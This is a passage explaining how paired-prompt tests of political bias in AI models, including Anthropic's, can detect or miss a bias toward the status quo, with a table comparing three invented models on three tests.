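Suppose a test covers ten laws, five that Democrats want to change and five that Republicans want to change. A model that always recommends keeping the law will side with each party five times. Its average political lean is zero, although it has the strongest possible preference for the status quo.

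Anthropic's method compares the two answers in each pair instead of averaging political lean across all topics, so opposite leans on different topics don't cancel out. A model would lose points if it defended either the Affordable Care Act or the Electoral College better than it criticised it. The test can therefore detect a model that argues more skilfully for whatever is already in place.

Anthropic's test can miss a bias towards the status quo. Some of its prompts ask whether the model would support something. If one user asks about raising the minimum wage and another asks about lowering it, a model that gives both the same thoughtful warnings about changing it has treated them equally and should pass. Under the reversal test, however, rejecting both changes is a reason to suspect status quo bias. Anthropic's test also leaves out arrangements that both parties accept, because its pairs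 come from opposing political views. If Democrats and Republicans both supported local school funding, a model could defend it in every conversation without lowering its score.

The table compares how three invented models would do on these tests and on the earlier test that swaps the labels "current law" and "proposal".

| Model | Average political lean | Paired requests | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|
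| Favours Democrats' policies | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Argues better for current law | Passes if each party wants to change as many laws as the other | Fails | Fails |
| Argues both sides equally well, but advises against any change | Passes on the same condition | Passes | Fails |

Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of political bias might give quite different results, and it has released its prompts and grading instructions. Researchers could label each request in a pair as defending current law, attacking it or neither, then record which answer was better. They could also add pairs with the labels swapped.
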